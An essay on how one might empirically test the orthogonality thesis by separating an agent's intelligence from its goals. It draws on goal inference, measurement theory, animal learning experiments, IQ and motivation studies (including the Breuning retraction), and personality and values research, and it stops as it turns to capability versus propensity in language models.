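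An agent's history is a less certain guide when its goals may differ from what the process that shaped it favoured. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as efficient uses of a limited brain in the environments where people evolved, which would reveal much about the human planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

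Their example of looking inside an agent is a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

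Her algorithm would reveal the difference. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. The algorithm is better evidence than the call itself, because it shows her estimate and her goal separately.

We still need to know what the parts of the algorithm mean. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable called "probability of winning" might not represent that probability, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. An investigator could test the label by improving Alice's hand and checking whether the variable rises. If it rises only sometimes, it could be a poor estimate of her chance of winning or a good estimate of something else, such as how impressed Bob will be. This is a smaller version of the chess problem, but an investigator who can change one input at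 a time is much better placed to solve it than someone who can only watch Alice play.

### Armstrong's test for having a goal

In his earlier paper, Armstrong judged an agent's goals by the outcomes it reliably reaches. A machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts could be a competent planner that wants ice cream or a perverse planner that wants to avoid making it, or it could simply follow a fixed habit. Under his test, the machine always counts as the competent planner, which is a normative assumption. Armstrong says in his later paper that observers need assumptions of this kind, and this one is sensible for a machine that overcomes varied obstacles to make ice cream.

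The test gives the wrong answer for people who try and fail. A beginner who loses from every opening reaches the same outcome from very different starting positions, so the test implies that the beginner's goal is to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this kind of inference when economists make it, pointing out that people who miss an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. Armstrong did consider it very tricky to say what counts as a goal-based agent.

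A better test is to make the task easier and see what changes. If the beginner's opponent starts without a queen, a beginner who wants to win should win more often, while one who wants to lose will look for ways to give the advantage back. Some numerical measures of goal-directedness in AI systems involve estimating first what a system can do, then how much of that ability it uses. The chess test works only if the beginner knows enough to exploit an extra queen. If an agent's planner were so poor that it produced the same behaviour for every goal, making the task easier would not reveal what the agent wanted.

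## What a test of the relationship would have to measure

Even researchers who could measure skill and goals separately would have to decide what relationship to look for. People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three different claims, and each one calls for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A certain level of intelligence can go with a certain goal | One example of an agent that has both |
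| Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the agents that exist or that people will build | A sample of those agents |
| Making an agent more intelligent leaves its final goals unchanged | An intervention that raises intelligence and alters nothing else |

In his paper, Bostrom states the thesis as a claim about which pairings of intelligence and final goals are possible, but he also writes of the "independence of intelligence and final goals", which sounds like a claim about correlation. Elsewhere he says that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values, so he doesn't expect builders to produce all goals equally often.

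### One example

A single brilliant agent whose goal was to count grains of sand would refute the claim that intelligence rules out such goals, but showing that nearly every other goal is also compatible with brilliance takes a general argument. Arbital offers one based on the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the statement that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true.

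Arbital admits that this argument is very generic, and on its own it proves too much. The claim that some mind can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd has just as many chances to be true, but no mind can do that. The size of the space of possible minds supports the thesis only if nothing rules out the pairing of intelligence and goal, and critics of the thesis believe something does.

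### An intervention

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him as saying that anyone who accepts that version can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". His objection applies to the claim that greater intelligence does not change goals. Someone who claims only that an educated villain is possible can agree with Aaronson that education usually improves people.

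Better conduct after schooling wouldn't show that greater intelligence had improved people's goals. A father who learns some medicine and stops bleeding his feverish child is treating the child better, but he wanted the child to recover all along. Schools also teach values directly, so a pupil may become cleverer and kinder without either change causing the other. A fair test would need a comparison group that received the same moral teaching but gained less skill.

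The test would also need a rule for what counts as the same goal. Suppose a machine guards whales because it thinks they are fish, then learns that they are mammals and stops. Its goal hasn't changed if it was to protect fish, but it has changed if it was to protect the large sea animals it was guarding. In *The obliqueness thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that more intelligent agents revise their picture of what exists, and that there is no known satisfactory method for translating old values into the new picture. If she is right, some changes of goal will have no clear description, and a researcher who hasn't fixed a rule beforehand could report either that the goal changed or that it stayed the same.

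Theories conflict on whether to expect agents to keep their goals. Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to keep their final goals, but he lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete a rarely used part of its utility function to save memory. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals at all, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to pursue it by the right means. This argument is about what rationality requires, so an agent might still keep its goals.

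*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent AI could have the sole goal of making paperclips, but disputes that it would keep such a narrow goal as it improved itself. The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes, or agents devoted to becoming more intelligent regularly losing to agents with narrow goals.

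The first observation tracks how agents change, while the second concerns which agents survive. Competition can make a goal rare even if no agent changes its goals. A commenter also doubted that competition favours intelligence, since ants are very successful.

### Correlation, convergence and independence

Arepo's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes possible relationships between intelligence and motivation among agents. Correlation means that an agent's general intelligence predicts its motivations, convergence means that motivations become more predictable as intelligence rises, and independence means that there is no relationship or only a very weak one.

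Intelligence can correlate with goals even if more intelligent agents don't converge on the same goal. Suppose that less intelligent agents collect either coins or stamps, while more intelligent agents either heal the sick or feed the hungry. Intelligence then predicts a great deal about an agent's goal, but the goals of the more intelligent agents are no easier to guess than those of the others. Arepo points out that even with a strong correlation of this kind, superintelligences could be neither moral nor friendly to people.

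Goals could also become less predictable as intelligence rises. Arepo sets this case aside because "universally benevolent ostriches" wouldn't help anyone if superintelligences wanted all sorts of things. A commenter replied that the case deserves attention because it would mean that giving machines good goals becomes harder as they improve.

Several defenders of the thesis thought Arepo was attacking a view few experts hold. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the real thesis is a claim about possibility, and that the case for worrying about AI needs further arguments, such as the argument that agents with many different goals would all seek power. Another commenter used the thesis only to answer people who argue that a superintelligence would be very nice because smarter people tend to be nicer.

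The claim about possibility is enough to refute the view that intelligence guarantees good goals, but not the more common optimistic view that intelligence makes good goals likely. The stronger reading of the thesis is not confined to beginners. One reader of Arepo's essay admitted having thought that the thesis was researchers' main reason for concern, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues against the thesis in its strong form.

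### Goals have no natural order

An ordinary correlation requires numbers, or at least a ranking, for both variables. A tester can score agents' intelligence, although the scores depend on how the tester weights the problems. But goals don't come in any order. Counting sand ranks neither above nor below making paperclips, so the goal axis of Bostrom's graph has no direction. Arepo concludes that drawing such a graph requires choosing one standard of value and plotting how closely each agent conforms to it.

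Most people in this debate care about how benevolent an agent's goals are, but a test could also measure how consistent they are, and this could easily give a different answer. Taylor argues that unintelligent agents can't be expected to have the orderly preferences of expected-utility theory, while highly intelligent agents will come close to having them, because inconsistent preferences let others take their money.

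As a child, Arepo wanted to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut, then worked out that the two required such different skills that nobody could do both. Intelligence may rule out many combinations of goals in this way, though it may also suggest new ones. If so, intelligence would correlate with consistency, but that would not show that it correlates with kindness, since a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is as consistent as an agent can be.

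One could also score each agent by how often it agrees with a typical person about which of two outcomes is better. This has the advantage of needing only rankings, but it leaves out how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. The two walkers with the umbrella would have the same goal by this measure, because they ranked every outcome in the same order, yet they chose differently because one minded getting wet more.

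Scoring goals on a single scale can completely hide their relationship to intelligence. Suppose every less intelligent agent is indifferent to people, while half of the more intelligent agents are devoted to them and half are cruel. If devotion counts as 1, indifference as 0 and cruelty as −1, both groups average 0 and the correlation between intelligence and benevolence is 0, even though anyone who knows an agent's goal can tell which group it belongs to.

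### Measuring dependence without an order

Mutual information is a measure of how much one learns about one thing, on average, by being told another. It needs no order, only categories and the probability of each combination:

I(Q; G) = Σ P(q, g) × log₂[P(q, g) / (P(q) × P(g))]

Here q runs over the levels of intelligence and g over the goals. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. It is zero exactly when intelligence and goals are independent.

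Suppose that half of all agents are less intelligent and spread evenly over four goals, and that the other half are more intelligent and split evenly between the first two of those goals.

| | 1. Collect stamps | 2. Heal the sick | 3. Collect coins | 4. Feed the hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| More intelligent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| All agents | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

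Someone who knows nothing about an agent has about 1.81 bits of uncertainty about its goal. If the agent is less intelligent, four goals are equally likely and the uncertainty is 2 bits. If it is more intelligent, only two goals are left and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning the agent's intelligence therefore reduces the uncertainty to 1.5 bits on average, and the mutual information is the difference, about 0.31 bits. This is also a case of convergence in Arepo's sense, because the more intelligent agents are easier to predict.

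Suppose a researcher cares only whether agents collect things or help people, and so merges goal 1 with goal 3 and goal 2 with goal 4. Both groups of agents are then half collectors and half helpers, so the mutual information is exactly zero and the convergence disappears. If the researcher instead merged stamps with healing and coins with feeding, all 0.31 bits would remain, though there is no obvious reason to group the goals that way.

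Researchers have to choose goal categories coarse enough for several agents to share each one. Merging categories can remove dependence but never create it, which is a reason to keep them fine. But if they are so fine that no two agents in a finite sample share a goal, each goal identifies one agent and therefore its intelligence, and the sample shows the full 1 bit of dependence whatever the true dependence is. The choice also has to depend on the question researchers want to answer. For example, people worried about human survival might reasonably treat stamps and coins as the same goal.

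### When one measure contains the other

All this assumes a measure of intelligence that excludes motivation, but most scores include it. Suppose an agent's test score is its ability multiplied by its effort. Ability is 1 or 2, effort is 0.5 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common, so ability and effort are independent.

| Ability | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
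| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score correlates at about 0.69 with both effort and ability, so it measures each equally well. A researcher who treated the score as a measure of ability alone would conclude that abler agents care more about the task, even though no such relationship exists.

Contamination can also conceal a real relationship. If every agent with an ability of 2 made an effort of 0.5, and every agent with an ability of 1 made an effort of 1, all of them would score 1. The test would show no differences between the agents, even though their ability and effort were perfectly negatively correlated.

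Measures of goals have the same weakness. If a researcher judged doctors' benevolence by how many patients they cured, skilful doctors would seem kinder than clumsy ones who cared just as much. Sampling more agents wouldn't help in any of these cases, because the error is in what the score measures.

### Several traits and several methods

Psychologists have long had a partial remedy. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every test score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method used to measure it. They therefore recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods that are as different as possible, and comparing all the correlations.

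An invented example shows what this can reveal. Researchers measure people's ability and benevolence, first by asking colleagues to rate them and then by watching how they behave in set tasks. The correlations come out as follows:

| | Ability, rated | Benevolence, rated | Ability, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, rated | 0.60 | | |
| Ability, tasks | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Benevolence, tasks | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

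Rated ability barely predicts benevolence in the tasks, and rated benevolence barely predicts ability in them, so the 0.60 correlation between the two ratings would be misleading if used alone to conclude that able people are much kinder. The ratings most likely correlate because colleagues who think well of someone rate that person highly on everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Campbell and Fiske mention an early study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63.

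They set four requirements:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should agree substantially, as the 0.50 and 0.45 do here.
2. Those figures should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are both 0.10.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The 0.60 breaks this rule.
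4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Real measures often do badly. In rat data that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with a different apparatus correlated at only 0.48. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to 56 tests of AI models and found a bias test whose rankings of models were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

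Campbell and Fiske hold that researchers should check their measures in this way before testing any theory about how two traits are related. They also note that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. Effort is a nuisance to someone measuring ability, but it is what someone studying motivation wants to measure.

The remedy works only if the methods don't share a fault. Suppose that two different ability tests both give scores equal to ability times effort, and that each agent tries equally hard on both. The tests will agree perfectly, and both will still correlate with effort at 0.69. At least one measure of ability therefore has to come from a situation where the agent's usual motives don't affect how hard it tries.

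If intelligence and some goal always rose and fell together, no choice of methods could show whether they were two traits or one trait measured under two names, because the correlations would look the same either way. Campbell and Fiske would count that result against the tests, while a critic of the orthogonality thesis could say it showed that intelligence and the goal are linked. Their method can still handle a moderately strong relationship, as long as two measures of the same trait agree better than measures of different traits.

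Random error also matters because it makes relationships look weaker than they are. If only half the variation in each measure reflects the trait it is meant to measure, and the errors are unrelated, a true correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.2. A small measured correlation between intelligence and goals could therefore mean that the two are nearly independent or that the tests are poor. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a modern version of Campbell and Fiske's method that corrects for this error and uses formal statistical tests to compare the correlations.

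### Which agents to count

A correlation is always measured over some population. Byrnes thinks there may be no statistical relationship between intelligence and goals across all possible intelligent algorithms. He suggests defining that population as every possible one-megabyte program, of which there are 2^8,000,000, that counts as intelligent. He doesn't expect the machines people build to resemble a random draw from that set, because programmers don't choose programs at random. Arepo found the idea of such a population hard to understand, and replied that age and death are statistically related whatever one can imagine about the huge space of all possible old people.

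Even among possible programs, the answer depends on how one counts them. Taylor expects some goals to need less extra code than others because they can reuse code that the mind already has for thinking. Suppose that two goals take equally long to describe on their own, but reusing an intelligent agent's planner saves ten bits of code for one of them. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, agents with that planner will have this goal about a thousand times as often as the other. If all programs of the same length count equally, there may be no such difference.

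A test meant to predict what future AI systems will be like should sample the systems that people will build, and people choose the goals of what they build. Bostrom accepts this. One of his ways to predict a superintelligence's behaviour is to find out who will make it and what they will want it to do, provided they are competent enough to succeed. One of Arepo's critics of the usual argument borrowed a comparison with cars, which could in principle be given any goal, though we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals that real cars will have. But builders make mistakes, which a sample of only the machines they meant to build would leave out.

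Selection alone can produce a correlation between intelligence and goals. Suppose a company makes equal numbers of four kinds of machine: able and helpful, able and unhelpful, weak and helpful, and weak and unhelpful. Ability and helpfulness are uncorrelated at first. If the company scraps the able, unhelpful machines because they are dangerous, the correlation among the rest is 0.5, and intelligence seems to go with good goals. If it instead scraps the weak, unhelpful machines because nobody will buy them, the correlation is −0.5, and more intelligent machines seem to have worse goals.

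An outsider who studied only the machines on sale would measure either figure correctly but might learn nothing about what happens to a machine's goals when its ability improves. To find that out, the company would have to improve some of its weak machines and keep all of those, whatever goals they turned out to have.

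## Separating ability from motivation in animals and people

Researchers can separate an animal's ability from its motivation by changing what it gains from using what it knows. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment of this kind. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on.

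The first group made fewer errors (turns into blind alleys) each day. The third group was still making many errors on day 11. On day 12, after a single meal at the end of the maze, its errors fell sharply, and from then on it did at least as well as the first group. Ormrod (2008) says in a textbook that it did better. The first group had needed many meals to reach that standard, so one meal is unlikely to have taught the third group the whole maze. According to a Macmillan textbook, Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats already knew the layout and used this knowledge only once they had a reason to.

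Tolman called this latent learning. It shows that performance does not always reflect learning. Judged by its errors on day 11, the third group would have seemed to know far less than the first, but a day later the difference had gone.

Calling a turn into a blind alley an "error" presumes that the rats were trying to reach the end. A rat with nothing to gain there may have been exploring, in which case entering a blind alley was not a mistake. Ormrod also points out that the unfed rats improved somewhat before any food appeared. They may have learned without any reward, or getting out of the maze may have been a small reward in itself. The experiment doesn't settle which, but it relies only on the modest assumption that a hungry rat wants food.

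### Comparing one species with another

Tolman and Honzik compared rats with other rats, but researchers who compare rats with fish can't assume that the animals see the apparatus equally well, can work it equally easily or want the food equally badly. The psychologist Euan Macphail thought this difficulty undermined most of what his colleagues believed about animal intelligence. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he argued that researchers had struggled to show that any difference in performance between species came from intellect rather than from "contextual variables" such as perception or motivation. An editorial, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quotes his conclusion, which excluded humans, that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates".

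This became known as Macphail's null hypothesis. Researchers assume a null hypothesis until evidence rules it out, so Macphail was placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that species differ in intelligence. The lack of a proven difference between a goldfish and a monkey does not prove that they are equally intelligent.

The best-known attempt to meet that burden came from M. E. Bitterman in the 1960s. Macphail (1987) describes how Bitterman sorted the behaviour of various species into "ratlike" and "fishlike" on two kinds of problem. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns that food is on the left, say, and then the experimenter moves it to the right, then back again, and so on. Rats adjust faster with each reversal, but the fish in Bitterman's early experiments did not. In probability learning, one choice pays off more often than the other, for example 70 per cent of the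 time against 30. Rats tended to settle on the better choice, while fish chose it about 70 per cent of the time. (By this test, the people in Simon's guessing experiment were fishlike.)

The fish may have failed to improve because they were less hungry than the rats. Bitterman accepted that nobody could make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, since a day without food affects the two animals differently. He proposed varying hunger instead, a method he called control by systematic variation. The experimenter tests fish at several levels of hunger, from slightly hungry to very hungry. If the fish don't improve at any level, a difference in hunger can't explain why rats improve and fish don't. The experimenter can then vary the size of the reward, the brightness of the lights or the time between trials in the same way.

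This is a sound way to rule out one explanation, but others always remain. Six variables with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, and fish might succeed only when several settings are right together. The method also can't rule out a variable nobody has thought of. Later experimenters did get fish to improve over successive reversals by changing the training conditions. Even in Bitterman's own results, the kind of problem mattered, since turtles behaved like rats when choosing between places but like fish when choosing between things they saw.

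A single success shows that a species can do something, but failures, however many, don't prove that it can't. Macphail would not accept rankings of species until experimenters consistently reported that some of them failed at particular tasks. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this condition unfair because journals seldom publish failures, since a failure may be due to the animal's senses, movements or motivation. Macphail was asking for the right kind of evidence, but his field's publishing practices made it almost impossible to collect.

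Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, reviewed the evidence and accepted half of the null hypothesis, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind. They think there are differences of degree, mainly in how far a researcher has to allow for contextual variables to get a good performance. On this view, one species might solve a problem in almost any apparatus and another only when the lighting, the reward and the response all suit it. This makes the influence of context, which Macphail regarded as a nuisance, the thing to measure. It also fits Legg and Hutter's informal definition, since an animal that succeeds only in a carefully arranged setting achieves its goals in a narrower range of environments. But the researcher still has to check that the second species isn't just harder to motivate.

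### What people can do and what they usually do

Unlike rats and fish, people can be asked to do their best on a test. Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, the best a person can do when trying hard, from typical performance, what the person does on an ordinary day. The psychologist Lee Cronbach classified intelligence tests as measures of maximal performance and personality questionnaires, which ask how people usually behave, as measures of typical performance. The two can differ a good deal even within one task. When Paul Sackett and colleagues timed supermarket cashiers in the 1980s, those who were fastest when asked to work as fast as they could were often not the fastest on normal shifts.

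An intelligence test therefore measures ability only if the person makes close to a maximal effort. Test designers try to encourage this. The manual for one widely used children's test tells examiners to encourage a child who gives up with phrases such as "I think you can do it", and to keep up morale, the questions run from easy to hard. This may not be enough, especially in research studies, where nothing depends on the score.

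Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, pooled experiments that randomly assigned people to be offered either a reward for doing well on an IQ test or nothing. Any difference in average scores should therefore have come from the reward. Across 46 samples with 2,008 participants, the reward raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations. Since IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, this is nearly 10 points.

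The gain was much larger for people who had scored low to begin with. It was 0.94 standard deviations in the 23 samples with a below-average IQ and 0.26 in the 23 above-average samples. Bigger rewards also seemed to work better, with small ones adding 0.16, medium ones 0.58 and large ones 1.63. Duckworth and colleagues inferred that a high score takes both intelligence and effort, while a low score may come from a lack of either.

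If those figures were right, IQ scores would be badly contaminated, much like the invented test scores that equalled ability multiplied by effort.

### The retraction

The figures were wrong. One of the pooled studies, published in 1978 by Stephen Breuning and William Zella, reported that pupils in special education classes scored much higher when offered record albums, portable radios or tickets to sporting events. In 1987, an official investigation found that Breuning had fabricated results in other work. According to Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling, researcher’s IQ test paper is retracted* (2025), Zella, who had only analysed the data, eventually agreed that the study "probably never happened". The journal retracted it in December 2024.

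Duckworth and colleagues then redid their analysis without Breuning's data and retracted their paper in May 2025. Warne (2025) says in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* that those data made up almost a quarter of the total. Warne, whose inquiries led to both retractions, works for a company that sells an IQ test, but the revised figures he reports come from the retraction notice.

| Estimate | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
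|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues, as published | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Without Breuning's data | 0.47 | 7.1 |
| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.16 | 2.4 |

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect and reject those that don't. According to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), all four tests for such bias were strongly positive after Breuning's study was removed, compared with only one before. After the correction, the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

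The comparison by baseline IQ is now doubtful too. Breuning's supposed pupils were in special education, so they almost certainly fell in the below-average group and would have inflated its figure of 0.94. Albums and radios may also have counted among the larger rewards. The above-average samples are less likely to have been affected, and their gain was already small.

The second part of the retracted paper, which the researchers say needs no correction, was a study of 251 boys. Observers watched 15 minutes of video of each boy taking an IQ test and rated how hard he seemed to be trying. Boys who seemed to try harder scored higher and did better in later life. When the researchers removed the part of the scores associated with effort, intelligence explained 31 per cent of the differences in school performance instead of 40 per cent, and 1.6 per cent of the differences in adult employment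 instead of 5.0 per cent. However, a boy who finds the questions easy may look keener than one who is stuck, so the observers may partly have been rating ability.

### Newer experiments on effort

The psychologists Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) ran three randomised trials with about 1,200 adults in total. Paying people for better scores produced no statistically significant gain in any of the trials. The combined estimate of the gain was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and larger payments worked no better than smaller ones. This is close to the corrected figure from the older studies, but the populations differ. Gignac (2018) notes that only two of the 46 samples in the 2011 analysis were adults, and schoolchildren who have no choice about taking a test may be easier to motivate with money than adults who volunteered for one.

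Bates and Gignac also found a correlation of about 0.28 between people's scores and how hard they said they had tried. This suggests that effort matters only if people judge their own effort well, and someone who has just struggled with a test may conclude that they didn't try very hard. *Is trying harder enough* reports a study in which 393 adults said before a test how hard they intended to try, and afterwards how hard they had tried. Scores correlated at 0.24 with the reports made afterwards, but at only 0.03 with the intentions.

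The same paper describes two further experiments that used pay to estimate the effect of effort itself. Each participant took a paper-folding test, and then half of them, chosen at random, heard that they would get £2 if they did better on a second version. The logic is that if pay affects scores only by making people try harder, then

effect of effort on score = effect of pay on score / effect of pay on effort

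In the first experiment, with 500 people, pay increased the effort people said they would make, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was only 0.04. In the second, with 1,237 people, the estimate was 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62.

*Is trying harder enough* concludes that effort has no causal effect on cognitive scores, or a negligible one. The second interval is too wide to support that, because the results are consistent with a fairly large effect as well as with none. The estimate is the change in scores divided by the change in effort, and £2 didn't change people's effort by much. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the scores. For example, if pay raised effort by 0.2 units, a chance error of 0.05 in the scores would shift the estimate by 0.25.

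In the second experiment, the effort people intended to make on the second test correlated at 0.27 with their scores on the first. Their later intentions can't have caused their earlier scores. Either doing well made people keener to continue, or people who were good at folding problems also tended to try harder. Either way, ability and motivation go together in this group, even if effort does little to raise the score.

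Motivation can still matter. Warne grants that a bored person who answers at random will do terribly. But the trials show that most adults who have agreed to take a test already try hard enough that a little more effort makes little difference. Gignac, Bartulovich and Salleo (2019), in *Maximum effort may not be required for valid intelligence test score interpretations*, had already questioned the assumption that scores rise steadily with effort. If moderate effort is enough, an IQ test can separate ability from motivation reasonably well without measuring motivation. That works for people because they usually understand what the tester wants and are willing to go along with it, whereas a rat or a fish can't agree to do its best.

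### Intelligence and personality

Since IQ scores seem to be a fairly clean measure of ability, psychologists can compare them with measures of personality. The largest recent comparison, *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022), combined 272 samples with a total of 162,636 people. Most of the studies measured the "Big Five" traits with self-report questionnaires.

| Trait | Correlation with general intelligence |
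|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.02 |
| Extraversion | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.17 means that openness and intelligence share about 3 per cent of their variation. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises the correlation only to 0.20. The correlation is stronger for some parts of openness than others. It is 0.25 for interest in ideas and 0.16 for openness about values, which goes with liberal and unconventional views.

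These figures may understate how closely the traits are linked, because intelligence tests measure maximal performance and questionnaires measure typical behaviour. Anglim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's ratings of their own intelligence correlate with their test scores at only about 0.33. If two measures of intelligence correlate no more strongly than that, a correlation of 0.25 for interest in ideas is quite high.

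The correlation between openness and intelligence also depends on the questionnaire. It is 0.25 instead of 0.17 on one version of the Big Five, but that version includes questions about how clever people think they are. The part without those questions correlates with intelligence at 0.13. Some psychologists think the questions belong there because intelligence is a component of openness. On that view, the two are related by definition, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are independent.

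The zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness is the more striking result for the debate about orthogonality, because people who expect intelligence to bring kindness might have expected a clearly positive one. Intelligence also had a correlation close to zero, at 0.02, with a separate trait that covers honesty and humility. However, it went with slightly less altruism on one questionnaire and slightly more compassion on another.

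Anglim and colleagues also discuss why interest in ideas would correlate with intelligence. One theory is that curious people put more effort into learning and so become more able. If so, curiosity should correlate more strongly with acquired knowledge than with abstract reasoning, but the correlations were almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.25. Another theory is that people come to like what they are good at. Ability would then shape what someone pursues, though this concerns their taste for certain activities, not what they care about most.

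### From traits to goals

A personality trait describes how someone tends to think, feel and behave, not what they ultimately want. An agreeable salesman may care about his customers or only about his commission. A curious student may love mathematics or may need it to become an engineer. Openness about values is even less like a final goal, because it is more about being willing to reconsider one's values than about having any particular ones.

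Questionnaires about personal values come closer to measuring goals. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* describes values as "broad, trans-situational goals" that guide people's lives. The questionnaires also partly avoid the problem that goals have no natural order. Researchers ask how much each person cares about several things, such as tradition, pleasure, power and the welfare of others, instead of placing people on one scale. *Personality traits and personal values* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that the links between traits and values are generally not large, so a correlation between intelligence and a trait can't substitute for one between intelligence and a value.

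Anglim and Marty (2024) gave a values questionnaire and intelligence tests to 15,552 Australian job applicants. The more intelligent applicants put more weight on self-direction, benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), and less on security, tradition and conformity. So intelligence and values were related in this group, in a direction that optimists about intelligence would welcome. But job applicants have a reason to present themselves well, and the more intelligent ones may have been better at guessing which answers an employer would like.

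PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes a recent contrasting result. In two large British samples, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that people with higher cognitive ability reported weaker moral intuitions. The two findings can both be true, because someone can care about other people's welfare without feeling strongly about loyalty or purity. They show how much the answer depends on which values a researcher asks about.

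Even a value may not be a final goal. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the psychologist Milton Rokeach's older survey listed 18 fundamental values separately from 18 instrumental ones. The questionnaire Anglim and Marty used is based on Shalom Schwartz's later theory, which arranges values by how well they fit together. Someone who rates security highly on it might want safety for its own sake or in order to bring up children. An intelligent person with a good income may care less about security only because they already have it. Their final goals could be the same as those of a poorer person who rates it highly.

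Human beings also have similar brains and upbringings, and their goals fall within a narrow range. The correlations in these samples therefore give little idea of what goals would accompany intelligence in a different kind of mind.

### What intelligence tests leave out

All these correlations use IQ tests or similar measures, but Bostrom defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that IQ and rationality are different. In his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, he defines rational thinking as forming beliefs that fit the evidence and acting to get what one most wants, given one's resources. He holds that IQ tests assess only part of what this requires.

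His explanation draws on the difference between maximal and typical performance. People taking an IQ test are told what the problem is and that they should think hard about it. In ordinary life, they have to notice for themselves that a problem calls for thought, that their first answer may be wrong, or that they are looking only at evidence they like. A person may therefore reason very well when asked to but seldom do so otherwise.

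In one experiment, Stanovich and Richard West asked some American students whether the United States should ban a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. They asked other students whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. The students were more in favor of banning the German car in America than the American car in Germany, and those with higher scores on a university entrance test were just as biased. Each student saw only one version, so they couldn't tell from the question that their consistency was being tested.

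Other biases decrease with intelligence, particularly when the task makes clear that there is a trap to avoid. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many such tasks into a single test of rational thinking, total scores correlated fairly strongly with cognitive ability. So intelligence and rationality are related, but a high IQ is still an unreliable sign of good judgement in some situations that matter a great deal for getting what one wants.

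This affects how the personality and values findings bear on Bostrom's thesis. If IQ tests measure only part of instrumental rationality, a correlation between IQ and benevolence could be higher or lower than the one between instrumental rationality and benevolence. Tests of rational thinking aren't a simple replacement, because many of them depend on assumptions about what people want. Treating a difference between the two answers to the car question as a bias assumes that students cared equally about deaths in both countries. A student who cared more about American lives, or about American jobs, could have given either answer without reasoning badly.

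Few researchers have directly compared people's cognitive biases with their values. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports that a search of three research databases in August 2023 found no work on individual differences in both. Most of what psychologists know about how ability relates to values therefore concerns the ability to solve test problems on request.

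## Separating capability from motivation in AI systems

An experimenter can give a language model a goal in one sentence, run it hundreds of times from the same starting point, and then change a single word of the instructions. This much control isn't possible with a rat or a student. But the model's results still depend on both its capability (what it can do when it tries) and its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice).

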